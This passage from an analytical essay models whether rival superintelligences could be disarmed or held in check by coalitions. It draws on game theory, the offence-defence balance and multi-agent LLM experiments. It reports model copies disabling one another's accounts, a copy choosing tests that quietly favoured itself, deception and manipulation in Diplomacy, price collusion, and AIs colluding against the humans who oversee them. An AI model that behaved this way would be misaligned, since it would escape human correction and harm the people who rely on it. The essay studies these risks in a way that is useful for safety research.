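In the simple model the leader must attack and the laggard must defend. The next version lets each choose the option with the higher expected payoff. The leader's calculation is the same as the one with Yudkowsky's payoffs, except that the chance of success now depends on the three durations and on whether the laggard defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein name lost trade and retaliation as possible harms from a failed attack, and expect leaders to attack almost always unless the harm would be substantial. They also expect laggards to defend almost always, because the attack disables a laggard that fails to hold out just as it disables one that doesn't defend, so even a small chance of holding out is worth the effort.

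Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a leader facing nuclear powers could not test a disarming first strike in advance. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could still suffer devastating retaliation. They doubt that a state could ever be certain enough of success to try.

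Winter-Levy also compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a window of vulnerability opens. This is close to the model's inequality, with adaptation as the defence. He adds that some advances would be much easier to hide than others. Rivals would notice a state filling the ocean with sensors, but might not notice that its AI had become better at analysing intelligence it already collected. In the model's terms, a hidden advance lengthens the effective lag, because the laggard doesn't know to start defending.

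### A laggard that strikes, and a leader in doubt

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next allow either AI to attack. If the leader chooses to defend, the laggard's attack succeeds when

lag + attack time < defence time

Suppose an attack takes 10 days, a defence takes 40 and the lag is 20. The laggard can attack 30 days after the leader's takeoff ends, 10 days before the leader completes its defence. But the leader could have attacked 20 days before the laggard. Whenever the laggard can attack before the leader's defence is complete, defence takes longer than attack, and the leader wins if it attacks at once.

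The laggard can therefore win only if the leader holds back, which gives the leader another reason to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that letting either side strike changes little. They rank a failed attack about as high as a successful defence, since both leave the two AIs in a long hostile standoff. If a failed attack could bring nuclear retaliation, that ranking would be wrong, and a leader able to defend itself would have good reason to do so instead of attacking.

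An AI may also be unsure whether it is ahead. In the first case, with a lag of 60 days, the leader's attack succeeds, while the laggard's attack fails if the leader attacks or defends. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard therefore has about an even chance of success. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, and if failure is as bad as success is good, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50.5 per cent, so this AI would not attack. Doubt also makes defence more attractive, since someone else may already be preparing to attack.

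Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AIs less certain of one another's capabilities. Political scientists often expect the opposite, because states that know each other's strength can more easily agree on terms. The suggestion depends on their assumption that the AIs can't make such agreements.

### Several rivals at once

If the leader has an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals, its chance of defeating all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. To reach 90 per cent overall, it would need about a 98 per cent chance against each. It would also have to divide its resources among five attacks, which would make each one slower. Every additional AI is a possible attacker as well as a target, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a larger number of AIs to encourage defence.

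If the rivals shared software, the leader's chances against each of them would no longer be independent. If all five had the same weakness, finding it could let the leader compromise them all, and its chance against the whole group would stay at 90 per cent. In an intermediate case, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of finding a weakness common to all five and, if it doesn't find one, a separate 75 per cent chance against each. Its chance against any one rival is still 90 per cent, but its chance against all five is 69 per cent.

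The model's structure also makes the outcomes of the contests depend on one another. If attack and defence take the same time against every rival, the rival closest behind the leader is the hardest to beat, and a leader fast enough to beat that one will beat the rest. Extra rivals then reduce the leader's chances only by diverting its resources or by narrowing the gap to the runner-up. The 59 per cent figure holds only if the rivals differ in ways unrelated to one another, for example in how they built their defences.

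Much of today's software is shared in this way. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, describes how flaws in the web programming language PHP led some operators in Europe and elsewhere to take sites offline from 21 October. The flaws exposed organisations with little else in common at the same time. Going offline was a crude but quick defence. A rival AI that did the same might survive, but it would lose much of its influence while disconnected.

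### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. One traditional measure is the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker must spend 3 million dollars to defeat a defender who has spent 1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change when both sides spend more.

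One of their models concerns software flaws. A system contains N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it too. If the attacker's effort is enough to find A flaws and the defender's enough to find D, the expected number the attacker can use is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

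| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so greater effort by both helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, their discoveries increasingly overlap and the attacker's gains shrink to nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, in which small armies leave gaps along a border that larger armies fill.

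Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on the early part of this curve when they suggest that attack may be quicker than defence. The later part could protect a less capable defender, because once it has repaired all ten flaws, even an attacker a thousand times as capable can't use them. But the repairs have to be nearly complete. If a system has a thousand flaws and each side finds 990, the attacker still has about ten that the defender missed, and one may be enough for a successful attack.

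The pattern holds only if full coverage of any one point stops an attack there and the defender can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because large numbers of interceptors would get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its missile 80 per cent of the time and the defender fires one per missile, two out of ten missiles get through, or twenty out of a hundred. More investment on both sides then helps the attacker, however much they have already invested. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might follow either pattern.

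Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that the defender gains if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which could happen if they use similar AI tools. A laggard therefore benefits when its tools find the same flaws as the leader's, but similarity also hurts laggards as a group when they all share the same weaknesses.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a more recent model, is less favourable to defenders. It compares how much an extra unit of AI spending by the attacker raises insecurity with how much an extra unit by the defender lowers it. Before either side has invested, the comparison depends only on how effective each side's AI is. Once both have invested, the attacker's AI can also make the defender's less effective, and this matters more when the defender has invested more. A defender may therefore spend heavily without reaching the safe end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

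The offence-defence balance also differs by field and target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that in such fields even a much better AI might fail to counter what a somewhat weaker one has produced. It adds that near a performance ceiling, where the best systems can't pull far ahead, this balance may largely determine whether defence is feasible. An advantage for attackers could work against a would-be ruler, since it also helps weaker rivals retaliate.

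No single verdict could cover all these cases. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the balance, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the relative cost. The parties' welfare also may not fall steadily as the balance shifts towards offence. In the model from *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because deterring attacks then requires heavy spending on arms. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and cheaper.

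### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote when people could still find software flaws that automated tools missed. Since then AI has become extremely good at finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, about fifty partners had already found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and progress in security now depended on how quickly people could check, report and repair them. The report also noted that some volunteers who maintain open-source software had asked Anthropic to slow down.

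The backlog then grew. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to company figures relayed by the security site Openwall (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by early November Anthropic's total of reported findings had risen from 23,019 to 37,966, while its public record listed only 217 as fixed. Anthropic had warned in May that it was probably missing some repairs, but even several times as many would leave a very large gap between findings and repairs. In October the company explained that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

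Some of the candidates were not real flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 25 reports and confirmed the other six as minor. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates, nearly all added after early September, and suggests that other people find and fix flaws while reports wait. If so, different searchers are often finding the same flaws, which in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model helps the defender, but only after somebody fixes them.

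Firefox fared much better. In a single release, its developer Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the Claude model had found. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* counts 423 security fixes in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous fourteen months combined. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that the defects in such software are finite and that defenders can at last find them all. Mozilla's engineers had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. They warn in a footnote that this could change if AI writes code too complex for people to understand, because new flaws might then appear as fast as tools could find the old ones.

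Firefox and the open-source projects had similar tools for finding flaws, but Firefox and those projects could fix them at very different speeds. Anthropic says that companies using one of its other models repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses organisations that are slower to make repairs. They benefit from the security work of the large technology firms whose products they use, but often run software of their own that nobody else will defend.

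Attackers are getting faster too. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, notes that an AI agent can use a rumour of a flaw to find it before a repair is public. In an earlier post, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can make repairs and deliver them to users quickly. In the lag-attack-defence model, AI has shortened attack time and one component of defence time, and the other components now make up most of defence time.

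*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds that when attacks are very cheap, a defender's best strategy is to put all its additional investment into faster response and none into finding more flaws. This strategy lowers expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, compared with investing only in discovery. A defender can thus do well without keeping every attacker out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rule this out by definition, because a successful attack in their model is permanent.

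It is hard to say how much of this evidence applies to rival superintelligences. The delays come mostly from people checking reports and writing repairs, and an AI that maintained its own code might face few such delays. Exploiting a flaw is also far easier than disabling a rival for good. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, but a low number of attacks is a poor measure of how easy they would be, because an attacker may have the means but no reason to strike. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* likewise criticises using deaths in war to measure the balance between offence and defence.

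### Bargains, repeated contests and partial success

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs will not bargain. They argue that rivals would have reason to hide their strength and that a leader could accept concessions and then attack anyway. They allow, however, that large gains from trade might make a deal stable.

These models also cover only a single encounter. A defence that stops 90 per cent of attacks has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten independent attacks, so if several AIs survive the first encounter, that outcome may be temporary. A victory by one AI may also be temporary if disabled rivals can recover or new ones appear.

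The assumption with the largest effect is that outcomes are certain once the durations are known. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing it with a probability that depends on the resources each side commits. If the leader spends C₁ and the laggard C₂ in computing power, one possible formula for the leader's chance of winning is

C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

where a larger m makes a given advantage count for more. A leader with twice the computing power wins 67 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 97 per cent if m is 5. A lead of one hour, which guaranteed victory in the simple model whenever attack and defence took equally long, would now give odds barely better than even.

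The speed of takeoff matters again when outcomes are graded, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise. If resources grow in line with capability and m is 1, a six-month lead gives the leader a 56 per cent chance of winning when capability doubles every eighteen months, and a 98 per cent chance when it doubles every month. Their alternative formula uses the difference between C₁ and C₂ instead of the ratio. The choice of formula can determine whether waiting helps the leader. If both sides grow by the same amount each month, the difference stays constant while the ratio shrinks towards one, so the leader's advantage fades only under the ratio formula.

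### Whether the model escapes the circle

The inequality itself is not circular, because it includes a rival that can defend itself and predicts several survivors for some parameter values and one winner for others. Hanson and Yudkowsky could both accept it and disagree only about the parameter values.

Choosing those values can reintroduce the assumption that critics object to. "Attack time" means the time needed to disable a rival permanently, so anyone who estimates it at ten days is claiming that ten days would be enough to overcome the rival's existing protections. These may include armies, security teams and earlier AI systems, all in place long before the rival's own superintelligence begins to build a defence. Someone who leaves them out will get a short attack time and a single winner, for the same reason that the leading AI wins in a scenario where everyone else stands still.

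The model can represent existing protection as either a longer attack time or an earlier start on defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defenders such a head start by automatically detecting and repairing flaws. In the first of the two cases above, the laggard would survive if its preparations began more than 55 days early. It is uncertain whether protection built by weaker systems would hold against a superintelligence. Mozilla's experience suggests that it might in software that people can fully understand, but provides little evidence about persuasion, sabotage or weapons nobody has yet invented.

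The lag is the easiest of the three durations to estimate, because researchers can compare the dates on which different companies reach the same level of ability. Repair times give a rough idea of defence time for ordinary software. Attack time is much harder to estimate, because nobody has ever permanently disabled every rival. The 0.92 depends mostly on the guess that an attack would take days.

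## Coalitions among rival AIs: game theory and experiments

A leader that could disable any single rival within days might still lose to several that act together. Suppose each AI's strength is a single number, allies can add their strengths together, and the stronger side always wins. A leader of strength 30 can beat any one of four rivals of strength 20, but it loses to any two of them, whose combined strength is 40. If the rivals' strength stays the same while the leader's grows, the leader is safe from all four together only when its strength exceeds 80.

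| Leader's strength | Rivals who must unite to beat it | Chance that enough unite, if each joins with probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 69% |
| 50 | 3 | 31% |
| 70 | 4 | 6% |
| More than 80 | Even 4 are too few | 0% |

If all five AIs grow at the same rate, the leader keeps its advantage of 1.5 to 1 over each rival, and two rivals together can always beat it. To be safe from all four together, it needs an advantage of more than 4 to 1 over each. If the rivals follow the same growth path as the leader but six months behind, the leader has that advantage only if capability doubles in less than three months. If capability doubles every eighteen months, any two rivals can stop the leader.

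The leader could also attack its rivals one at a time. If it gains each victim's full strength without losing any of its own, it has 50 after the first conquest, and the other three can beat it only if they all unite. After the second, it has 70 and the last two rivals have 40 between them, so they cannot beat it even together. If conquest adds nothing to the leader's strength, any two surviving rivals can still beat it.

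Allies may also waste some of their strength. Against a leader with a strength of 30, two rivals with a strength of 20 each win only if they can use more than three-quarters of their combined strength. Three such rivals need to use more than half, and four need to use more than three-eighths.

### How coalitions could stop a small lead from growing

Millidge argues that coalitions are the main reason to doubt that a small early lead would grow into world domination. The argument starts from strategy games such as Civilization, in which land supports cities, cities produce research and soldiers, and soldiers win more land. A player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents tends to stay ahead until the end. Human opponents anticipate this and form alliances against the strongest or most aggressive player. These alliances shift for a while and then usually settle into two blocs of almost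 equal strength.

Millidge expects something similar if several AIs finish the race at roughly the same time. The first could outcompete any one of the others but not a group of them, and all of them would be intelligent enough to realise this. The result would be an oligopoly, a small number of AIs with unequal power whose coalitions roughly balance. Millidge also thinks AIs would suffer less than human organisations from internal conflict and poor communication as they grow. A leading AI's growth might therefore slow later than a large company's or an empire's, in which case the coalition would have to do more to restrain it.

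By Millidge's own account, the argument fails if growth is extremely fast, or if the winner of the race to self-improvement gains a decisive advantage before the others catch up. It also depends on rivals caring about their relative power and communicating easily. Millidge concedes that players of a game meet these conditions better than historical empires did.

Games are also weak evidence here because the players normally start out equal, whereas defenders of the first-mover argument expect one AI to be far ahead when the others arrive. Millidge's claim is therefore conditional, like the careful version of the claim it opposes: if several AIs emerge close together, coalitions can keep any of them from ruling.

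### Why a coalition might not form

Joining forces against a strong power is only one option for its rivals. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of the foreign-policy advice that language models give, contrasts such balancing with "bandwagoning" (siding with the strong power) and "buck-passing" (leaving others to resist it).

Buck-passing, a form of free-riding, is most tempting while the leader is still easy to stop. When two of the four rivals are enough, each would prefer to let the others fight, since it will be just as safe if they win. If each joins with a probability of one half, there is a 31 per cent chance that too few do. Once the leader reaches 70, all four must take part, so none can leave the fight to the others, but a single refusal would save the leader.

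Rivals may also notice the danger too late. The leader's strength must double about 1.4 times to grow from 30 to 80. If it doubles every year and the others stand still, they have seventeen months to form an alliance of four. If it doubles every month, they have about six weeks. A leader can shorten this time by hiding its progress. Two rivals who believe its strength is 30 will think they are strong enough to attack, but will lose if it is really 50.

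The leader can also look for allies. With one rival on its side it has 50 against 60, and with two it has 70 against 40. Suppose three rivals have agreed to beat the leader and share the world's resources equally. The leader can offer two of them 40 per cent each and keep 20, which all three prefer. The abandoned partner and the fourth rival can then offer one of the leader's new allies 45 per cent to change sides again. Under every possible division, some winning group could do better by agreeing on a different one. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core, and it gives no reason to expect any particular alliance to last.

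An ally of the leader also faces the risk that the leader will no longer need to keep its promises once the other rivals are gone.

### Private information and the commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. In principle they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses. Suppose a leader and a rival dispute a prize worth 100, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The leader expects 50 from a war and the rival 30, so any division that gives the leader between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

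Private information is one obstacle to such a deal. If the leader knows that its real chance of winning is 90 per cent, it expects 80 from a war and will accept nothing less. A rival who believes the chance is 60 per cent will not concede more than 70. The leader can say that it is stronger than it looks, but a weaker leader would say the same. Proving its strength might also weaken the leader's position, because showing a rival a secret method of attack may teach the rival how to defend itself.

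The other obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one could later gain by breaking it. Suppose both know that the leader's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent next year. The leader could then demand at least 80, leaving the rival with no more than 20. A war today is worth 30 to the rival, so if it cares mostly about the long run, it should fight now. The leader would gladly promise not to use its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Faster growth worsens the problem because the shift in power is larger and comes sooner.

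The same obstacles arise inside a coalition. Its members can't easily verify how much each contributes, and they have to settle in advance who gets the leader's resources. A member that seized all those resources would have 50 and become the next leader.

### Reading code and making binding agreements

AIs might be able to solve these problems in ways that states can't, because they are software that other programs can read. Researchers study this possibility with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, no matter what the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each.

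The outcome can change if each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work. The simplest such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. When two copies meet, each player gets 3, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but changing a single character in either program would end it.

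A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can exploit it. Two such programs cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make them both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists.

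Real AIs would rarely know this much about each other. They might be able to question a rival without seeing its internal workings, or know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore modelled programs that receive partial information about their opponents. In their experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs multiplied.

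Predicting what a program will do from its code is hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of programs that could see their opponents' code, analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the code. Language models are better at it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. A program with 88 per cent accuracy would judge all three of its potential allies correctly only 68 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent.

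These strategies were short scripts, whereas a modern AI consists largely of billions of numerical weights that nobody can read in the same way. Future AIs may be much better at interpreting one another, but an AI could still show its rivals one program and run another, or keep a hidden copy that the agreement didn't cover. Its rivals would therefore have to inspect its computers as well as its code.

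### Merging goals

Rival AIs could jointly build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals instead of checking each other indefinitely. Suppose that a war among the five AIs would destroy a fifth of everything, and that each would win with a probability proportional to its strength. The leader's expected share is then about 22 per cent of the original total, and each rival's is about 15. All of them would do better than in a war if the successor gave the leader's goals a weight of 27 per cent and each rival's 18. Millidge mentions a similar way to end a stalemate, in which the AIs share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth.

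A merger removes the commitment problem once it takes effect, because no separate parties remain to break the agreement. Reaching that point is difficult because every AI must make sure that the successor has the agreed goals, and none wants to hand over its resources first. A leader that expects to be much stronger next year also has little reason to accept 27 per cent today.

If every AI capable of resisting joined an irreversible merger, the result would be a singleton, though the first superintelligence would not rule alone. A binding treaty that left the AIs separate could have the same effect. The better AIs are at making agreements, the less likely a first mover is to conquer them, but the less likely they are to remain independent. Coalitions therefore preserve a balance of power only if AIs cooperate well enough to contain a leader but not well enough to unite.

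A merger could also leave out some of the rivals. Three of the four would together have 60, more than the combined 50 of the leader and the fourth rival. An alliance formed for defence could then itself take over the world.

### Copies of one model

The analysis so far treats each AI as a single party with its own goals, but companies run many copies of the same model. If two of the four rivals were copies of the leader and shared its goals, they would side with it, giving its bloc 70 against the other two rivals' 40.

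Identical copies don't necessarily share goals, though. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing work. Researchers ran the test 120 times with each model. Two of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, usually ended the conflict by force or never settled it. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce.

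In several of those runs the copies agreed to hold a performance contest and keep the winner's version. The copy working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result. The copies had in effect invented a way to commit themselves, although nothing forced the losers to give way. However, some copies of the Mythos models locked the others out before negotiating, which suggests that a stronger AI may agree to terms only once it has won.

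Copies also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game together, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time. Copies can therefore predict one another, which should help them act as a bloc, but they are also likely to make the same mistake.

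When AIs form coalitions, a shared label may matter more than a shared origin. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games where the whole group had to elect a leader or agree on whom to remove. Favouring one's own family brought no reward. When the researchers told the agents which family each belonged to, the groups split along those lines in every configuration, and the success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent on average. The splits followed the labels even when the labels were false, and disappeared when the researchers withheld them. If superintelligences behaved this way, an AI might win allies by falsely claiming to belong to their family, though they would presumably have better ways than labels to find out who shared their goals.

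### Coalitions with people and against them

People could also join a coalition. If human institutions in the opening example had a strength of 15 because they controlled chips and electricity, a single rival with their support would have 35 and could beat the leader, so a weaker AI would have good reason to seek human help.

AIs might instead unite against people, who can shut down or retrain any of them. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry about one version of this, in which AIs that are supposed to check one another's work collude instead. The transparency that would let AIs trust each other enough to stop a leader would also help them deceive their overseers. Keeping them unsure whether they can trust one another would hinder both kinds of cooperation.

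Agents have already cooperated in ways their operators did not intend. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident in which about 700 of 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles that nobody had designed. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of agents that ended their own runs to get information for others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent in one such swarm had tried to report or stop it. The agents were working on similar tasks and may not have seen anything to report, so this is far from a conspiracy against humanity. But it does not support the hope that some AIs will reliably warn people about the others.

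### Alliance games

The board game Diplomacy is a natural test of whether language models unite against a player who pulls ahead, because its seven players negotiate in private and nobody can progress far without allies. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model. A player's relations with the others usually worsened as its territory grew, which is necessary for the others to balance against it. OpenAI's o3 was unusual in staying on good terms with the others while it had a large army.

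Those good relations seem to have limited o3's lead. It finished 0.65 points ahead of another strong model when the players could negotiate, but 3.1 points ahead when they could not. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. So a leader may avoid provoking a coalition by giving up some of its gains.

Players were least likely to keep the promises that a coalition most needs. Across four models, they broke 35 to 51 per cent of their promises overall. They usually kept promises to stay neutral, but broke 60 to 78 per cent of promises to join an attack and 66 to 76 per cent of promises to support another player's units. A language model judged whether each promise had been kept and counted a failure to act as a breach, so some breaches may have been mistakes rather than betrayals.

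Duffy and colleagues also set up a position in which all the other players were hostile to Turkey, and told Turkey to win them over. Posing as an administrator and demanding obedience improved another player's attitude in 31 per cent of attempts. All the targets were copies of one small model, so the result may not generalize to more capable systems. But it shows that a leader might break up a coalition by manipulating its members, without offering them anything.

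Newer models kept their word more often in a simpler game of conquest. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each of four players had a secret pair of regions to capture. Players could privately agree to send each other troops or not to attack each other, but nothing enforced their deals. The AI players kept about 70 per cent of their agreements, slightly more than human players did, and sent a deceptive message in 20 per cent of their negotiations. If each partner independently keeps its word 70 per cent of the time, an alliance that depends on three partners will hold about 34 per cent of the time.

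Alliances still helped players win. When O'Neill and colleagues barred a player from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 per cent. Restricting it to one partner reduced the rate to 16.7 per cent, so the freedom to change partners also helped. A player told to deceive when necessary won 32.7 per cent of its games.

Adding players can also make war more likely. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing, and a player did best by attacking alone. War broke out in 65 per cent of games between two players and 81.3 per cent of games among three. Letting two players exchange non-binding messages reduced the figure to 42.5 per cent. When two players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

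Chupilkin attributes the effect of a third player to greater uncertainty and fear of being attacked first, but nearly all of it could come from simply having one more player who might attack. If each player independently attacks with a probability of 41 per cent, war breaks out in 65 per cent of games between two players and 79 per cent of games among three, even though no player has become more aggressive. The players' choices weren't fully independent, so this is only a rough check. The players also had no way to form an alliance of two against one.

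Few experiments come closer to the problem of containing a leading AI. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes work on coalition formation among language models as "conspicuously absent" from earlier research. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives some agents more power than others over a shared resource and finds that cooperation is fragile under such inequality. But its four agents could not communicate, punish one another or form coalitions, so they lacked the usual means of restraining a powerful member.

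A closer test would give one player a growing advantage, enough to beat any other player alone but not all of them together, and let the others make agreements they could verify. Even then, the players would be language models in a game, with nothing of their own at stake. Their behaviour also depends heavily on who trained them. In the prisoner's-dilemma-style games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four Anthropic models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and two small OpenAI models less than 7 per cent. If training can make that much difference between current models, we can infer very little about superintelligences from their average behaviour.

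### Teams with no one in charge

A leader also has the organisational advantage of needing no one's agreement to act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured a modest version of this advantage by comparing one agent that served several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings where the users' requests competed for something scarce.

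In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while a team of separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for one of the GPT models.

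If the rivals in the opening example lost the same proportion of their strength, three of them would have an effective strength of 28 and lose to a leader of 30, while four would have about 37 and win. But the loss varied greatly between settings. When four agents had to get software repairs approved before a deadline, the Opus 5 team achieved 81 per cent of the best result and the single agent achieved 92 per cent. At that level of efficiency, two rivals would still be enough to beat the leader.

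Messages could also arrive too late to matter. In a setting where agents placed group orders and bookings, one user made a special request. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view when completing the order in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the rerun succeeded in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 45 per cent without the rule.

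Adding a team leader also improved results on the shared budget at every team size, and better instructions let teams scheduling urgent medical appointments outperform the single agent. Coalitions of AIs might therefore overcome much of their disadvantage if they agreed on procedures beforehand. However, the users in these experiments were not enemies, though their requests competed, and no one was trying to keep the agents from organising.

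### Price collusion as a test of free-riding

Sellers who keep prices high together face much the same temptation as members of a coalition. They all gain if everyone keeps prices high, but each would gain more by undercutting the rest. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language models charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. The models avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

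This cooperation often breaks down as the group grows or its members become less alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two similar, patient sellers raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase rose to 36 per cent with three sellers, then fell to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. With two sellers, it was 10 per cent when one cared only about immediate profit, and 7 per cent when one had less information about past prices, since a seller can't credibly threaten to punish cheating that it can't see.

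Differences in ability weakened collusion less. A larger and a smaller version of the same model still raised prices by 21 per cent, with the larger setting the price and the smaller following. Five sellers can sometimes collude, too. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a similar market, where they agreed on minimum prices by the third round if they had a private channel. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

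The leader of such a group can end up worse off than its followers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put models from four companies into markets with four sellers, running each of 11 combinations 20 times. Google's Gemini started with the highest price and led others to raise theirs. Yet in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut it. An AI that organised resistance to a leader might likewise bear most of the burden while its allies got most of the benefit.

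Two sellers using a GPT model were enough to keep any of Lee's markets from settling, so a few unpredictable members may be able to destabilize a whole group. Lee used the companies' cheapest models with as little reasoning as possible, and more capable ones might punish cheating more consistently. But punishment works in a market because the sellers always meet again in another round. A member that deserts a coalition against a would-be ruler may never face its former allies again, because the would-be ruler may already have defeated them.

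## What past technological leads show

Unlike the players in those experiments, the states and armies of the past had something at stake. Several had large technological leads over their opponents, but none ever ruled the world. How far each got, and what stopped it, is some evidence about what a lead in AI might achieve.

### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

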